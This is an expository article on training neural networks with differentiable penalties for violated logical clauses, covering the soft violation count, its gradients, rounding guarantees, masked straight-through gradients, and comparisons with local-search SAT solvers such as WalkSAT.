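# Training neural networks with differentiable penalties for violated logical clauses

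## Logical clauses, network outputs and the missing gradient

A constraint loss is a term in a neural network's training objective that penalises outputs for breaking a logical rule. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Fitting the examples does not reliably produce outputs that obey the rules, even when every example does. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 rules for a collection of driving videos, including one that a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time. They kept only rules that the correct labels always satisfied, then trained six video models on the labels alone. More than 90% of the models' predictions broke at least one rule, and every model labelled some traffic lights both red and green.

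Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) distinguish two uses of such rules in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*. A rule can specify which outputs are admissible. It can also make up for missing labels. For example, if the training data give only the sum of two handwritten digits, the rule of addition lets a network learn to recognise the digits themselves. Both uses must overcome a mismatch, because a rule either holds or fails, while training proceeds by small continuous changes.

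### Atoms, literals and clauses

An atom is a basic statement that is either true or false, such as "this image shows a 3". A truth assignment gives every atom a value, 1 for true or 0 for false. A literal is an atom (a positive literal) or its negation (a negative literal), and a clause is a series of literals joined by "or". An assignment violates a clause if it makes every literal in the clause false, and satisfies it otherwise. A constraint in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is a set of clauses that must all be satisfied.

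Any formula built from "and", "or" and "not" has an equivalent in CNF, though the equivalent can be much longer. The rules that most need translating have the form "if a then b". Such a rule is equivalent to the clause (not a, or b), because both fail only when a is true and b is false. Extra conditions become extra negative literals, and extra permitted outcomes become extra positive ones. For example, the driving rule "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist" becomes (not crossing, or pedestrian, or cyclist).

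Mutual exclusion needs an even simpler clause, a pair of negative literals. The traffic-light rule is (not red, or not green), and 214 of the 243 driving rules have this form. To require that exactly one of several classes be true, *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) combines one long clause listing all the classes with a mutual-exclusion clause for every pair, giving 46 clauses for the ten digits.

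A clause with k literals on different atoms excludes one in every 2^k combinations of their values, so shorter clauses exclude more. Many short clauses together can exclude nearly all assignments. The driving videos have 41 labels, which gives about 2.2 trillion possible assignments, and the 243 rules leave 4,985,868 of them, or roughly one in 440,000.

A much smaller constraint is enough to show the difficulty with training. It comes from Yang, Lee and Park (2022), in *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, and has three atoms and two clauses:

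- (not a, or not b, or c), which is the rule "if a and b, then c";
- (not a, or b), which is the rule "if a, then b".

If a is true, the constraint forces b to be true, and then c as well. If a is false, both clauses hold whatever the other atoms are. The full picture fits in four rows:

| a | b | c | (not a, or not b, or c) | (not a, or b) | Clauses violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | holds | holds | 0 |
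| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | holds | fails | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | fails | holds | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | holds | holds | 0 |

No assignment violates both clauses, because one fails only when b is true and the other only when b is false.

### From scores to truth values

The last layer of a network typically produces one score for each atom, a real number of any size and either sign. The sigmoid function turns a score z into a number between 0 and 1:

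$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid maps a score of 0 to 0.5, large positive scores to values near 1 and large negative scores to values near 0. In the running example, the scores for a, b and c are about −0.85, −2.20 and 2.20, which give the outputs a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and c = 0.9. These outputs are usually read as probabilities that the atoms are true.

The sigmoid treats each atom separately. Where the atoms are competing classes, such as the ten digits an image might show, the usual choice is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

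$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax outputs always sum to 1. The outputs 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9 sum to 1.3, so they could only have come from sigmoids.

A clause needs truth values, so binarisation converts network outputs such as 0.3 to 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, with outputs of 0.5 or more becoming 1 and lower outputs becoming 0. The threshold is a convention, and changing it does not eliminate violations. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on their driving models, and more than 90% of predictions broke a rule at every threshold.

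Thresholding softmax outputs at 0.5 can make every atom in a group false. If three classes receive probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, none reaches the threshold, and the assignment violates the clause requiring at least one class. The alternative is to take the class with the highest probability, which always makes exactly one atom in the group true. *Casper* (2026) does this in a method that corrects network outputs to fit a constraint.

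With sigmoid outputs and the 0.5 threshold, (0.3, 0.1, 0.9) becomes the assignment (0, 0, 1). Atom a is false, so neither clause is violated. Yang and colleagues, however, treat a as a known fact, which is true whatever the network outputs for it. That changes the assignment to (1, 0, 1), which violates (not a, or b).

### The total loss and gradient descent

Training needs a single number to reduce, the loss. Most of it normally comes from the data. For an atom with a known label, the standard data loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct value. If a is really true, an output of 0.3 costs 1.20, and an output of 0.9 would cost only 0.11. A constraint loss joins this as a second term:

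$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{constraint}}$$

The weight λ (lambda) is a positive number that someone has to choose. Xu and colleagues write their objective in the same form, as the existing loss plus a weight times their constraint term. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, set λ automatically so that the two terms affect the network's weights with comparable strength.

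Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that the penalty weight λ sets the trade-off between the task and the constraint, and that the network's level of compliance is a by-product. In their example, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and it took seven complete training runs to find a weight that met this target without overshooting it. The driving experiments are consistent with this argument. Giunchiglia and colleagues added a differentiable penalty for broken rules with weights of 1, 10 and 100. They saw no significant fall in the number of rule-breaking predictions at any of these weights, and the weight of 100 never gave the best detection accuracy.

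Gradient descent is the procedure that reduces the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight w is the rate at which the loss changes as w grows, and the gradient is the list of all these derivatives. Each training step moves every weight a little way against its derivative:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η is a small positive step size. Because of the minus sign, descent raises the quantity when the derivative is negative (the loss falls as the quantity grows) and lowers it when the derivative is positive.

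The weights affect the loss only through the scores, which determine the outputs, which in turn determine the loss. The chain rule gives the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight as the product of the derivatives at each stage, summed over the routes when there are several. For a sigmoid followed by cross-entropy, Grosse shows in the machine-learning course notes *Lecture 1, Part 3* that the derivative of the loss with respect to a score is the output minus the label. If the label for a is 1 and the output is 0.3, the derivative is −0.7, and descent raises the score. If the output were 0.9, the derivative would be −0.1, and descent would raise the score by less.

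### Why counting violations gives no gradient

The obvious constraint loss is the number of violated clauses. It is zero exactly when the constraint holds and grows as more clauses fail, so it is a valid measure of violation.

In the running example, raising a from 0.3 to 0.31 leaves the count of violated clauses at zero because a still binarises to 0, as it does for any value below 0.5. Small changes to b and c don't change their truth values either, and even large ones would leave the count at zero because both clauses hold whenever a is false. The derivative of the count with respect to each output is therefore zero.

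The zero derivatives do no harm at these outputs, because no clause is violated. But suppose the output for a had been 0.7. The assignment is then (1, 0, 1), which violates the clause (not a, or b), so the count is 1. Raising b to 0.5 or lowering a below 0.5 would fix the violation. But raising b from 0.1 to 0.11, or even to 0.4, leaves the count at 1, as does lowering a from 0.7 to 0.69. The derivatives are all zero again, even though the network's outputs now need correcting.

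The three outputs are the coordinates of a point in a cube, and the threshold divides the cube into eight smaller boxes, one for each truth assignment. The count is constant inside each box and can jump only at the walls between boxes, where some output equals 0.5. Its derivative is undefined at these jumps and zero everywhere else.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the violation count with respect to the weights includes the derivative of the binarised value with respect to the output as a factor. That derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold, so the whole gradient is zero there, and increasing λ doesn't change it. A training run with the violation count in its loss would therefore take the same steps as a run without it, and would differ visibly only in logging a larger loss.

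This problem also arises outside logic. Grosse makes the same argument about minimising the number of misclassified examples, the most natural goal for a classifier. A small enough change in a weight does not alter a prediction unless the example is exactly on the decision boundary. Reinforcement learning can minimise the error count directly, by trying different outputs and learning from the results, but Grosse considers it far less efficient than gradient methods. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) lists thresholding, Boolean logic, sorting and rounding among the common programming operations whose derivatives are zero or undefined, and so useless for optimisation.

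Classifiers are trained on cross-entropy instead of the error count, which has no useful gradient. It is harder to find a substitute for the count of violated clauses because a violated clause, unlike a label, usually does not determine which way each output should move. For example, the clause (not a, or b) can be satisfied by lowering a or raising b, and it does not favour either change. Any replacement for the count therefore has to divide the correction between the outputs somehow.

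There are two main ways to get a usable derivative. One is to soften the truth values by skipping the threshold and computing with 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9 directly. The soft violation count does this by multiplying the degrees to which a clause's literals are false, and it agrees with the ordinary count whenever every output is 0 or 1. It varies smoothly between those extremes, but it also penalises uncertain outputs even when their binarised values satisfy every clause.

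The other way is to keep the truth values discrete and replace the derivative. The straight-through estimator, which Yang and colleagues use, binarises the outputs to compute the loss, then replaces the threshold's derivative with that of a simpler function to compute the gradient. The loss is therefore based on the actual truth assignment, but the gradient is not the true gradient of that loss, and a small step against it may not reduce the number of violated clauses.

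## Counting violated clauses with soft truth values

To compute the soft violation count, start with each literal's degree of falsity. If the network's output for an atom is x, this is 1 − x for the positive literal and x for the negative one. Multiplying the degrees within a clause gives the clause's value, and adding the clause values gives the count, U:

$$U(x) = \sum_{C} \; \prod_{i \in C^{+}} (1-x_i) \prod_{i \in C^{-}} x_i$$

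Here C⁺ is the set of atoms that appear in clause C as positive literals, and C⁻ is the set that appear as negative literals. *Artificial Neural Networks that Learn to Satisfy Logic Constraints* (Pinkas and Cohen, 2017) gives the example of the clause (A, or B, or not C, or not D), with outputs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 for A, B, C and D. Its violation value is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.3024.

U matches the ordinary count at 0/1 outputs because each product is then 1 if all the clause's literals are false and 0 otherwise.

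In the running example, the clause (not a, or not b, or c) has the value ab(1 − c) and the clause (not a, or b) has the value a(1 − b). At the outputs (0.3, 0.1, 0.9) these are 0.003 and 0.27, so U = 0.273. Expanding the two products and cancelling the ab terms gives U = a(1 − bc).

### The expected number of violations

U is also the expected number of violated clauses when each atom is independently true with probability x, because each clause's value is then the probability that all its literals are false. Kyrillidis, Shrivastava and colleagues (2019) prove this in *FourierSAT* for a rescaled polynomial. They write true as −1 and false as +1, so their polynomial for m clauses equals 2U − m.

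Random formulas give a quick check of the soft count. If every output is 0.5, a clause with three literals has the value 1/8, so 426 such clauses should give about 53 violations. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured average of 52.78 for random assignments to formulas of this size.

The probability that at least one clause fails cannot exceed U, the expected number of failures, so a random draw satisfies the whole constraint with probability at least 1 − U. In the running example, the probability of failure and U are both 0.273 because no assignment violates both clauses. In general U is larger. Writing the same clause twice doubles its contribution to U without changing the probability of failure, so U depends on how the constraint is written as well as on what it means.

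Treating the network's outputs as independent coins ignores any dependence between them. If two classes each have a softmax output of 0.5, a draw from the softmax always picks exactly one of them, but two independent coins pick both or neither half the time. The clauses for "exactly one" therefore give U = 0.5, and the loss penalises the network for dividing probability between two admissible answers.

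### Origins in energy functions

This sum of products comes from work on Hopfield networks and predates its use in training deep networks. In a Hopfield network, neurons with two states are joined by symmetric connections. Each neuron repeatedly sets its state from the weighted sum of its inputs, and these updates lower a quantity called the energy until the network settles. If the energy equals the quantity to be minimized in a problem, the settled state is a candidate solution. This search changes the neurons' states while the connection weights stay fixed, whereas training a modern network changes the weights.

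Wan Abdullah (1996), in *Logic Programming in Neural Networks*, reviews a method he had published in 1992 for turning clauses into such an energy. A set of clauses fails when all the literals of the first clause are false, or all those of the second, and so on. He replaced "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition. For the three rules "A if B and C", "D if B" and "C", the result is

$$E = \tfrac18(1-S_A)(1+S_B)(1+S_C) + \tfrac14(1-S_D)(1+S_B) + \tfrac12(1-S_C)$$

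where each S is +1 for true and −1 for false. Substituting S = 2x − 1 gives (1 − A)BC + (1 − D)B + (1 − C), which is the soft violation count of the three clauses.

The first term multiplies three neurons together, but an ordinary Hopfield network connects neurons only in pairs, so Wan Abdullah added higher-order connections. *Symmetric Neural Networks and Propositional Logic Satisfiability* (Pinkas, 1991) had already given algorithms for translating any propositional formula into an energy function and back, and had shown that extra hidden units can replace the higher-order connections. Pinkas's *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks* (1991) attaches a penalty to each assumption so that a network can handle rules that contradict one another. The Logical Boltzmann Machine, described in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez,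 2025), takes the same approach and gives the lowest energy to the assignments that satisfy a formula.

Pinkas and Cohen use the product both as the energy of a symmetric network and as a loss whose gradient trains the weights of a recurrent one. They also weight the clauses, with a penalty of 1000 for rules that a plan must obey and 1 for preferences such as avoiding needless moves.

### The derivatives in the running example

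Only the clauses that contain an atom contribute to its derivative. A clause with the atom as a positive literal contributes minus the product of its other literals' degrees of falsity, and a clause with the negative literal contributes plus that product. The contribution is large when the other literals are nearly false, which is when the clause depends on this atom to hold. At (0.3, 0.1, 0.9) the derivatives are:

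| Atom | From (not a, or not b, or c) | From (not a, or b) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b(1 − c) = 0.01 | 1 − b = 0.9 | 0.91 |
| b | a(1 − c) = 0.03 | −a = −0.3 | −0.27 |
| c | −ab = −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |

Gradient descent therefore lowers a and raises b and c. The first clause pushes b down, but the second pushes it up much more strongly. The push on a is by far the largest because making a false satisfies both clauses, but this is the wrong correction if a is actually true.

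Fixing a to 1 as a known fact changes the clause values to 0.01 and 0.9 and raises U to 0.91. The derivative for b is now (1 − c) − 1 = −0.9, and the derivative for c is −b = −0.1. Both outputs should therefore rise to reduce U, and the derivative for b is nine times as large in magnitude.

These are derivatives with respect to the outputs. By the chain rule, the derivatives with respect to the scores are these values multiplied by the derivative of the sigmoid, x(1 − x), which is 0.09 for both b and c. This gives −0.081 and −0.009.

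The factor shrinks as an output nears 0 or 1, so a confident mistake gets a weak correction. If b were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the penalty's derivative with respect to b would still be −0.9, but its derivative with respect to the score would be only −0.009. Cross-entropy with a label of 1 would have a derivative of −0.99 with respect to the score at the same output. Pinkas and Cohen note that their gradients can fade in this way, though they hardly observed it in their block-stacking planning experiments.

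### Rounding one atom at a time

If no clause contains the same atom twice, U is multilinear: with the other outputs held fixed, it is a straight line in each one. (A clause such as (p, or not p) breaks this condition. It can never fail, yet its value at p = 0.5 is 0.25, so it has to be deleted first.) The slope of a straight line between 0 and 1 is the difference between its ends:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i} = U(x_i = 1) - U(x_i = 0)$$

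In the running example, U is 0.91 when a is true and 0 when a is false, and the derivative with respect to a is also 0.91. Most derivatives describe only a very small step, but this one gives the exact effect of changing one atom from false to true while everything else stays fixed.

The straight line also lets us round the atoms' values without raising U. The current value of U is a weighted average of its values at the two ends, so at least one end is no higher. We can therefore go through the atoms in any order and set each to whichever truth value gives the lower U, given the atoms already set. Once every atom is 0 or 1, U is the number of violated clauses.

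With a fixed to true, the procedure starts at U = 0.91. Setting b to 1 lowers U to 0.1, and setting c to 1 lowers it to 0. The result (1, 1, 1) satisfies both clauses, unlike the thresholded assignment (1, 0, 1).

Success was certain because the initial U was below 1. Rounding ends at a whole number of violations no greater than the initial U, so it had to end at zero. The probabilistic reading leads to the same conclusion, because if the expected number of violations is below 1, at least one assignment must have none. Averaging the clause values instead of adding them, as Pinkas and Cohen do, lowers the threshold from 1 to 1/m for m equally weighted clauses. For the 243 driving rules, an average loss of 0.01 would be too high to guarantee zero violations.

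This argument uses the probabilistic method, associated with Paul Erdős, which proves that an object exists by showing that a random choice produces it with positive probability. Karalias and Loukas (2020), in *Erdos Goes Neural*, applied the method to neural networks for graph problems. Their loss includes a penalty for the probability of breaking a constraint, and they prove that a low enough loss guarantees that a good solution satisfying the constraint exists. *Tackling Prevalent Conditions in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes the resulting procedure as constructing a probabilistic objective, minimising it by gradient descent and then converting the probabilities into definite decisions.

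The rounding step is guaranteed not to worsen the loss if the loss is linear or concave in each variable. *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation* (2022) compares several soft objectives before and after rounding. A naive objective without this property got worse after rounding on two tasks, one in edge covering and one in circuit design.

### Why a threshold has no such guarantee

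Most networks in use apply a threshold to each output separately instead of using the clauses to round, so a low U guarantees much less.

A single clause with three positive literals, each with an output of 0.4, has a value of 0.6³ = 0.216, well below 1. Each atom is more likely false than true, but all three are unlikely to be false together. Rounding one atom at a time sets the first atom to true and satisfies the clause, whereas a threshold of 0.5 makes all three atoms false and violates it.

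The gap widens with longer clauses. Ten positive literals at 0.4 give a value of about 0.006, but the clause still fails after thresholding. A literal that becomes false when thresholded at 0.5 has a degree of falsity of at least 0.5, so a violated clause with k literals has a value of at least 1/2^k. Thresholding therefore violates no clause if U is below 1/2^k for the longest clause. This bound is 1/8 for three literals and 1/1024 for a clause listing ten digits.

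U can also overestimate the number of violated clauses. If every output of a driving model were 0.4, each of the 214 mutual-exclusion clauses would have a value of 0.16, and together they would add about 34 to U. Thresholding would make every label false, which violates none of these clauses. A fall in U during training can therefore reflect growing confidence, with no change in how many clauses the thresholded outputs violate.

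One remedy is to try several thresholds and keep the one that violates the fewest clauses. *MatSat* (Sato and Kojima, 2021), a solver that minimises a different soft count, does this with 200 levels between the smallest and largest values. Any threshold of 0.4 or lower would repair the three-literal example. But a single threshold for all outputs gives equal outputs the same truth value, so it cannot help when the constraint requires them to differ.

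### Flat points and poor local minima

The simplest constraint of that kind requires exactly one of two atoms, p and q, to be true. Its clauses are (p, or q) and (not p, or not q), which give

$$U = (1-p)(1-q) + pq$$

The derivative of U is 2q − 1 with respect to p and 2p − 1 with respect to q. At p = q = 0.5 both are zero, so gradient descent stops, although U is 0.5 and neither atom has a definite value. Any threshold makes both atoms true or both false, and either result violates the constraint.

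This point is a saddle. Moving p and q in the same direction raises U, and moving them in opposite directions lowers it. If the outputs start equal, descent keeps them equal and brings them to the saddle. If they differ slightly, the difference grows and descent moves towards one of the two solutions. Kyrillidis and colleagues prove that if all the derivatives of a non-constant multilinear polynomial are zero at a point, that point is a saddle. They consider such points rare in polynomials built from practical formulas, though some constructed examples have infinitely many.

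The polynomial can therefore have true local minima only on the boundary of the cube of possible outputs. Kyrillidis and colleagues show that at any such minimum, the outputs that are still fractional can be set to 0 or 1 arbitrarily without changing the polynomial's value. U is thus a whole number at every local minimum, and it is at least 1 if the constraint is unsatisfied. Apart from the slowing caused by the sigmoid, descent on the outputs themselves can get stuck only at a saddle once U is below 1.

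Poor local minima occur even with three atoms. Suppose six clauses, (not p, or q) and the five others like it, require p, q and r to be equal, and a seventh, (p, or q, or r), requires at least one to be true. Making all three true satisfies every clause. If all three are false, only the seventh is violated, but making any one atom true repairs it and breaks two others, so the count rises from 1 to 2. The derivative for each atom is +1 when all three are false, so descent holds them at zero.

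The minimum that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. If all three outputs are 0.4, each derivative is 0.04, and descent lowers the outputs towards the failing assignment. If they are all 0.45, each derivative is about −0.10, and descent raises the outputs towards the solution. Rounding one atom at a time from 0.4 also ends with all three false. This does not contradict the guarantee, because U is about 1.66 when all three outputs are 0.4.

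Softening the truth values cannot remove such traps. U agrees with the true count at every 0/1 point, and its derivatives there are the exact changes in the count from flipping one atom. Any assignment that gets worse whichever atom is flipped is therefore a local minimum of U. Traps are also to be expected because the problem is hard. A set of clauses is satisfiable exactly when the minimum of U is zero, and deciding satisfiability is NP-complete, so a descent method that always found the global minimum quickly would solve every problem in NP quickly. In a small-scale test, Wan Abdullah's program found the global optimum in only 11 of 16 trials. He suggested adding random noise so that the network could escape a local minimum.

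## Which way each atom is pushed

Gradient descent on the soft violation count raises the values of atoms that appear unnegated in a clause and lowers the values of those that appear negated. The strength of each push is the product of the other literals' degrees of falsity. This product is never negative, so a clause either pushes a literal towards true or doesn't push it.

At a truth assignment every factor in that product is 0 or 1, so the strength of the push depends only on how many of the clause's literals are true:

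- With no true literal, the clause fails and every factor is 1. Each atom in a positive literal gets a derivative of −1, and each atom in a negative literal gets +1. The positive literals' atoms are currently false and the negative literals' atoms are currently true, so every push is towards the opposite truth value.
- With exactly one true literal, that literal's factor is 0. The zero wipes out the derivatives of all the other atoms but not that of the true literal's own atom, which descent holds at its present value.
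- With two or more true literals, every derivative still contains a zero factor, and the clause pushes nothing.

### The masked gradient

Yang and colleagues keep only the pushes from violated clauses. One term of their loss multiplies each clause's value by an indicator, which is 1 for a violated clause and 0 for a satisfied one, and treats the indicator as a constant when differentiating. The term then averages over all m clauses. If c₁ violated clauses contain an atom as a positive literal and c₂ contain it as a negative one, adding up the −1s and +1s gives the masked gradient:

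$$\frac{c_2 - c_1}{m}$$

This holds for any atom that is not a known fact. A straight-through estimator passes the derivative from the truth value back to the network's output. In the running example, the assignment (1, 0, 1) violates only the clause (not a, or b). Atom b has c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, so its masked gradient is −1/2 and gradient descent raises b. The masked gradient is 0 for c because it appears in no violated clause, and for a because it is a known fact.

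Yang and colleagues read the formula as a heuristic for believing a literal when more of the violated clauses contain it than contain its negation. At a single truth assignment, however, violated clauses cannot disagree about an atom. A clause that contains b as a positive literal is violated only when b is false, and one that contains "not b" only when b is true, so c₁ and c₂ are never both positive. All the violated clauses that contain an atom therefore push it towards its opposite value, and their number affects only the strength of the push.

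Real conflicts arise in other ways. With soft values, one clause can push an atom up while another pushes it down, as happened to b at the outputs (0.3, 0.1, 0.9). Training on a batch of inputs also produces conflicts, because each input has its own truth assignment. One input may violate (not a, or b) with b false, which pushes b up, while another violates (not a, or not b, or c) with b true, which pushes b down. A network that can tell the two inputs apart can correct both, but the pushes tend to cancel in any weight that shifts b the same way for every input. Other loss terms can also oppose the push, including the data loss and the term Yang and colleagues add for satisfied clauses.

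### Clauses that a flip would break

The masked gradient ignores satisfied clauses that a flip would violate. Satisfiability solvers count these clauses too. *An Iterative Path-Breaking Approach with Mutation and Restart Strategies* (2018) defines an atom's make score as the number of violated clauses that flipping it would satisfy, and its break score as the number of satisfied clauses that flipping it would violate. The net gain in satisfied clauses is the make score minus the break score.

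The exact derivative of U contains both scores. It equals the change in the number of violations when the atom goes from false to true, so it is break minus make for a false atom and make minus break for a true one. The masked derivative, before averaging, is minus make for a false atom and plus make for a true one. The table compares them in the running example, with a known to be true:

| (a, b, c) | Violated clause | Masked, b | Masked, c | Exact, b | Exact, c |
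|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (not a, or b) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (not a, or b) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (not a, or not b, or c) | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | none | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

At (1, 0, 0), raising b would repair one clause and break the other, so the exact derivative is 0. The masked derivative is −1 because it includes only the repair. Flipping b alone gains nothing, but b has to rise to reach (1, 1, 1), the only solution with a true.

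Following the masked gradient eventually satisfies both clauses, though not directly. Suppose b starts at 0.1 and c at 0.2, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the masked derivative from each output. After four steps b reaches 0.5 and becomes true. The other clause now fails, so b falls back to 0.4 while c rises to 0.3. From then on b alternates between 0.4 and 0.5, and c rises by 0.1 every second step. After ten steps both are at 0.5 and both clauses hold. With the exact derivative at the truth assignment, neither output would have moved.

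The soft violation count avoids this standstill without a mask. With a true, U is 1 − bc. Its derivatives at the starting outputs are −0.2 for b and −0.1 for c, so training raises both outputs. Kyrillidis and colleagues see this as the advantage of continuous optimisation, because the polynomial can fall by small amounts before any clause changes truth value, whereas local search makes progress only when the number of satisfied clauses increases.

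Ignoring break scores can also turn a standstill into an endless cycle. The seven clauses discussed earlier require p, q and r to be equal and at least one of them to be true. When all three are false, the exact derivative keeps them false, while the masked derivative is −1 for each atom and pushes it up. If all three outputs are 0.4, one step of 0.1 makes all the atoms true and solves the problem.

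If the outputs are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the same step makes only p true. Two clauses now fail, and they push p down by 0.2 and q and r up by 0.1 each. After that step only q is true, then only r, then only p again. The outputs repeat every three steps, always with two violated clauses, one more than at the start.

The two derivatives also differ once the constraint holds. At (1, 1, 1) the exact derivative keeps b and c at true, but the masked gradient is zero, so this term does not counteract the data loss if it pushes one of them down. *GaloisSAT* (Kim, Portner and colleagues, 2026), a satisfiability solver that uses gradients, adds up the values of all the clauses at a sampled 0/1 assignment without a mask, so its backward pass uses the exact derivative, including the clauses that a flip would break.

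### What local search does with make and break

GSAT and WalkSAT, the classic local search algorithms for satisfiability, start from an assignment, usually random, and flip one atom at a time. GSAT chooses each flip by the full score. According to *Focused Local Search for Random 3-Satisfiability*, it makes the flip that reduces the number of violated clauses the most, or increases it the least if no flip reduces it.

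WalkSAT picks a violated clause at random and flips one of its atoms, which always repairs that clause. According to *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026), it flips an atom with a break score of zero if the clause has one. Otherwise, it flips a random atom with a fixed probability and the atom with the lowest break score the rest of the time.

WalkSAT flips atoms from the same set that the masked gradient pushes, those in violated clauses. But WalkSAT chooses among them by their break scores, which the mask removes. At (1, 1, 0), a is fixed, so WalkSAT can satisfy the violated clause by flipping either b or c. Flipping b would break (not a, or b) and flipping c would break nothing, so WalkSAT flips c and reaches a solution. The masked gradient instead pushes b and c equally hard.

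Experiments on local search suggest that break is the more useful score. Balint and Schöning, in *Choosing Probability Distributions for Stochastic Local Search*, picked a random violated clause and gave each atom in it a flip probability proportional to

$$\frac{c_m^{\,\text{make}}}{c_b^{\,\text{break}}}$$

They expected the best values of both constants to be above 1, which would favour high make and low break. On random formulas with 1,000 variables and three literals per clause, a very good setting was 3.6 for the break constant but only 0.5 for the make constant, so a higher make score lowered an atom's chance of being flipped. Ignoring make worked almost as well. On formulas with 10,000 variables, a version that used only break, with a polynomial in place of the exponential, succeeded in all 1,000 runs, compared with 996 for the version that also used make.

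This result does not carry over directly to the masked gradient. WalkSAT and Balint and Schöning's solver can ignore make because they first choose a violated clause, so every candidate has a make score of at least 1. The masked gradient does not select a clause first, so it needs make to identify the atoms to move. The preference for break also depends on the task. *Should Algorithms for Random SAT and Max-SAT be Different?* (2016) uses both scores for problems where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible, but warns that make can lead the search into local optima much faster.

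Yang and colleagues compare their method to local search. They treat each clause independently and add up the pushes, which is fast on graphics processors, but they accept that the resulting gradient may not reflect the constraint as a whole.

### Equal pushes and oscillation

Making one literal true is enough to satisfy a violated clause, but when every atom's value is exactly 0 or 1, the penalty pushes all the clause's literals toward true equally. For example, if a clause requires at least one of ten digits and none is true, the penalty raises all ten outputs equally because the clause doesn't distinguish between the digits.

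The trouble this causes is easiest to see when exactly one of three atoms must be true. The clauses are (p, or q, or r), (not p, or not q), (not p, or not r) and (not q, or not r). The masked derivatives, before averaging, depend only on how many atoms are true:

| True atoms | Violated clauses | Masked derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 for every atom |
| One | 0 | 0 for every atom |
| Two | 1 | +1 for the two true atoms, 0 for the false one |
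| Three | 3 | +2 for every atom |

Suppose all three outputs start at 0.45 and the step size is again 0.1. Every atom is false, so every output rises to 0.55 and all three become true. Three clauses then fail, so every output drops to 0.35. The next step brings them back to 0.45, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. A smaller step narrows the oscillation around 0.5 but cannot end it, because equal outputs always receive equal pushes.

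The exact derivative would cause the same oscillation, because it equals the masked derivative when all three atoms are false or all three are true. In those states, flipping a single atom breaks no satisfied clause. Each atom's derivative is correct for flipping that atom alone. When all three are false, for example, flipping any one removes the only violation. The sum of the three derivatives therefore predicts that flipping all three will remove three violations, but flipping them together actually adds two.

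Such predictions add up reliably only for atoms that share no clause. The same problem arises in parallel local search. *A Survey of Parallel Local Search for SAT* (Arbelaez and Codognet, 2013) describes a method that flips variables together only if they are independent, and usually needs fewer flips than GSAT. It also describes PGSAT, which divides the variables into groups and flips the best variable in each group at the same time. More groups make PGSAT faster up to a threshold, beyond which performance drops considerably. The best number of groups varies between problems and correlates with how densely the clauses connect the variables.

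Roli and Blum (2001) likewise found that a critical level of parallelism gave the best results when the aim was to satisfy as many clauses as possible. In *Criticality and Parallelism in Combinatorial Optimization*, Macready, Siapas and Kauffman also found this effect outside logic, in models from statistical physics and the travelling salesman problem. As they made local search more parallel, solutions first improved and then got sharply worse, until they were no better than random search.

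Gradient descent updates every output at once, but this is not necessarily harmful because an atom flips only when its output crosses the threshold. The number of simultaneous flips therefore depends on the step size and on how far apart the outputs are.

### What breaks the tie

The oscillation can end if the outputs are unequal and the steps are small enough. Suppose p, q and r start at 0.45, 0.44 and 0.43. With steps of 0.1, they still cross the threshold together and cycle as before, since equal pushes preserve the gaps between them. With steps of 0.01, p reaches 0.50 while q is at 0.49, so only p is true, every clause holds and the pushes stop. When all three atoms start false, the highest output crosses the threshold alone if the step is no larger than the gap between it and the next highest.

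A shrinking step size helps to separate atoms that large steps would flip together. In *TurboSAT*, Dai, Yu and colleagues (2025) update all the variables of a satisfiability problem at once, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold every 30 iterations. They intend the large early steps for exploration and the small later ones for refinement, and they reset the rate every 360 iterations to escape local minima. Updating one variable at a time would prevent simultaneous flips, but Dai and colleagues criticise an earlier solver, DiffSAT, for doing this because it limits parallelism.

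Kim and colleagues add independent noise to each atom's score before choosing its truth value, so atoms with the same score can get different truth values.

Soft truth values can also give the strongest push to the literal closest to true, a preference that binarisation removes. At outputs of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty for the clause (p or q or r) has a derivative of −0.81 for p and −0.54 for each of q and r. Some soft versions of "or" lack this preference. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a three-literal clause that a fuzzy logic can treat as fully satisfied when every output is 0.34. This happens, for example, if "or" adds the outputs and caps the total at 1. Gradient descent then doesn't favour any literal, and a threshold of 0.5 makes all three false.

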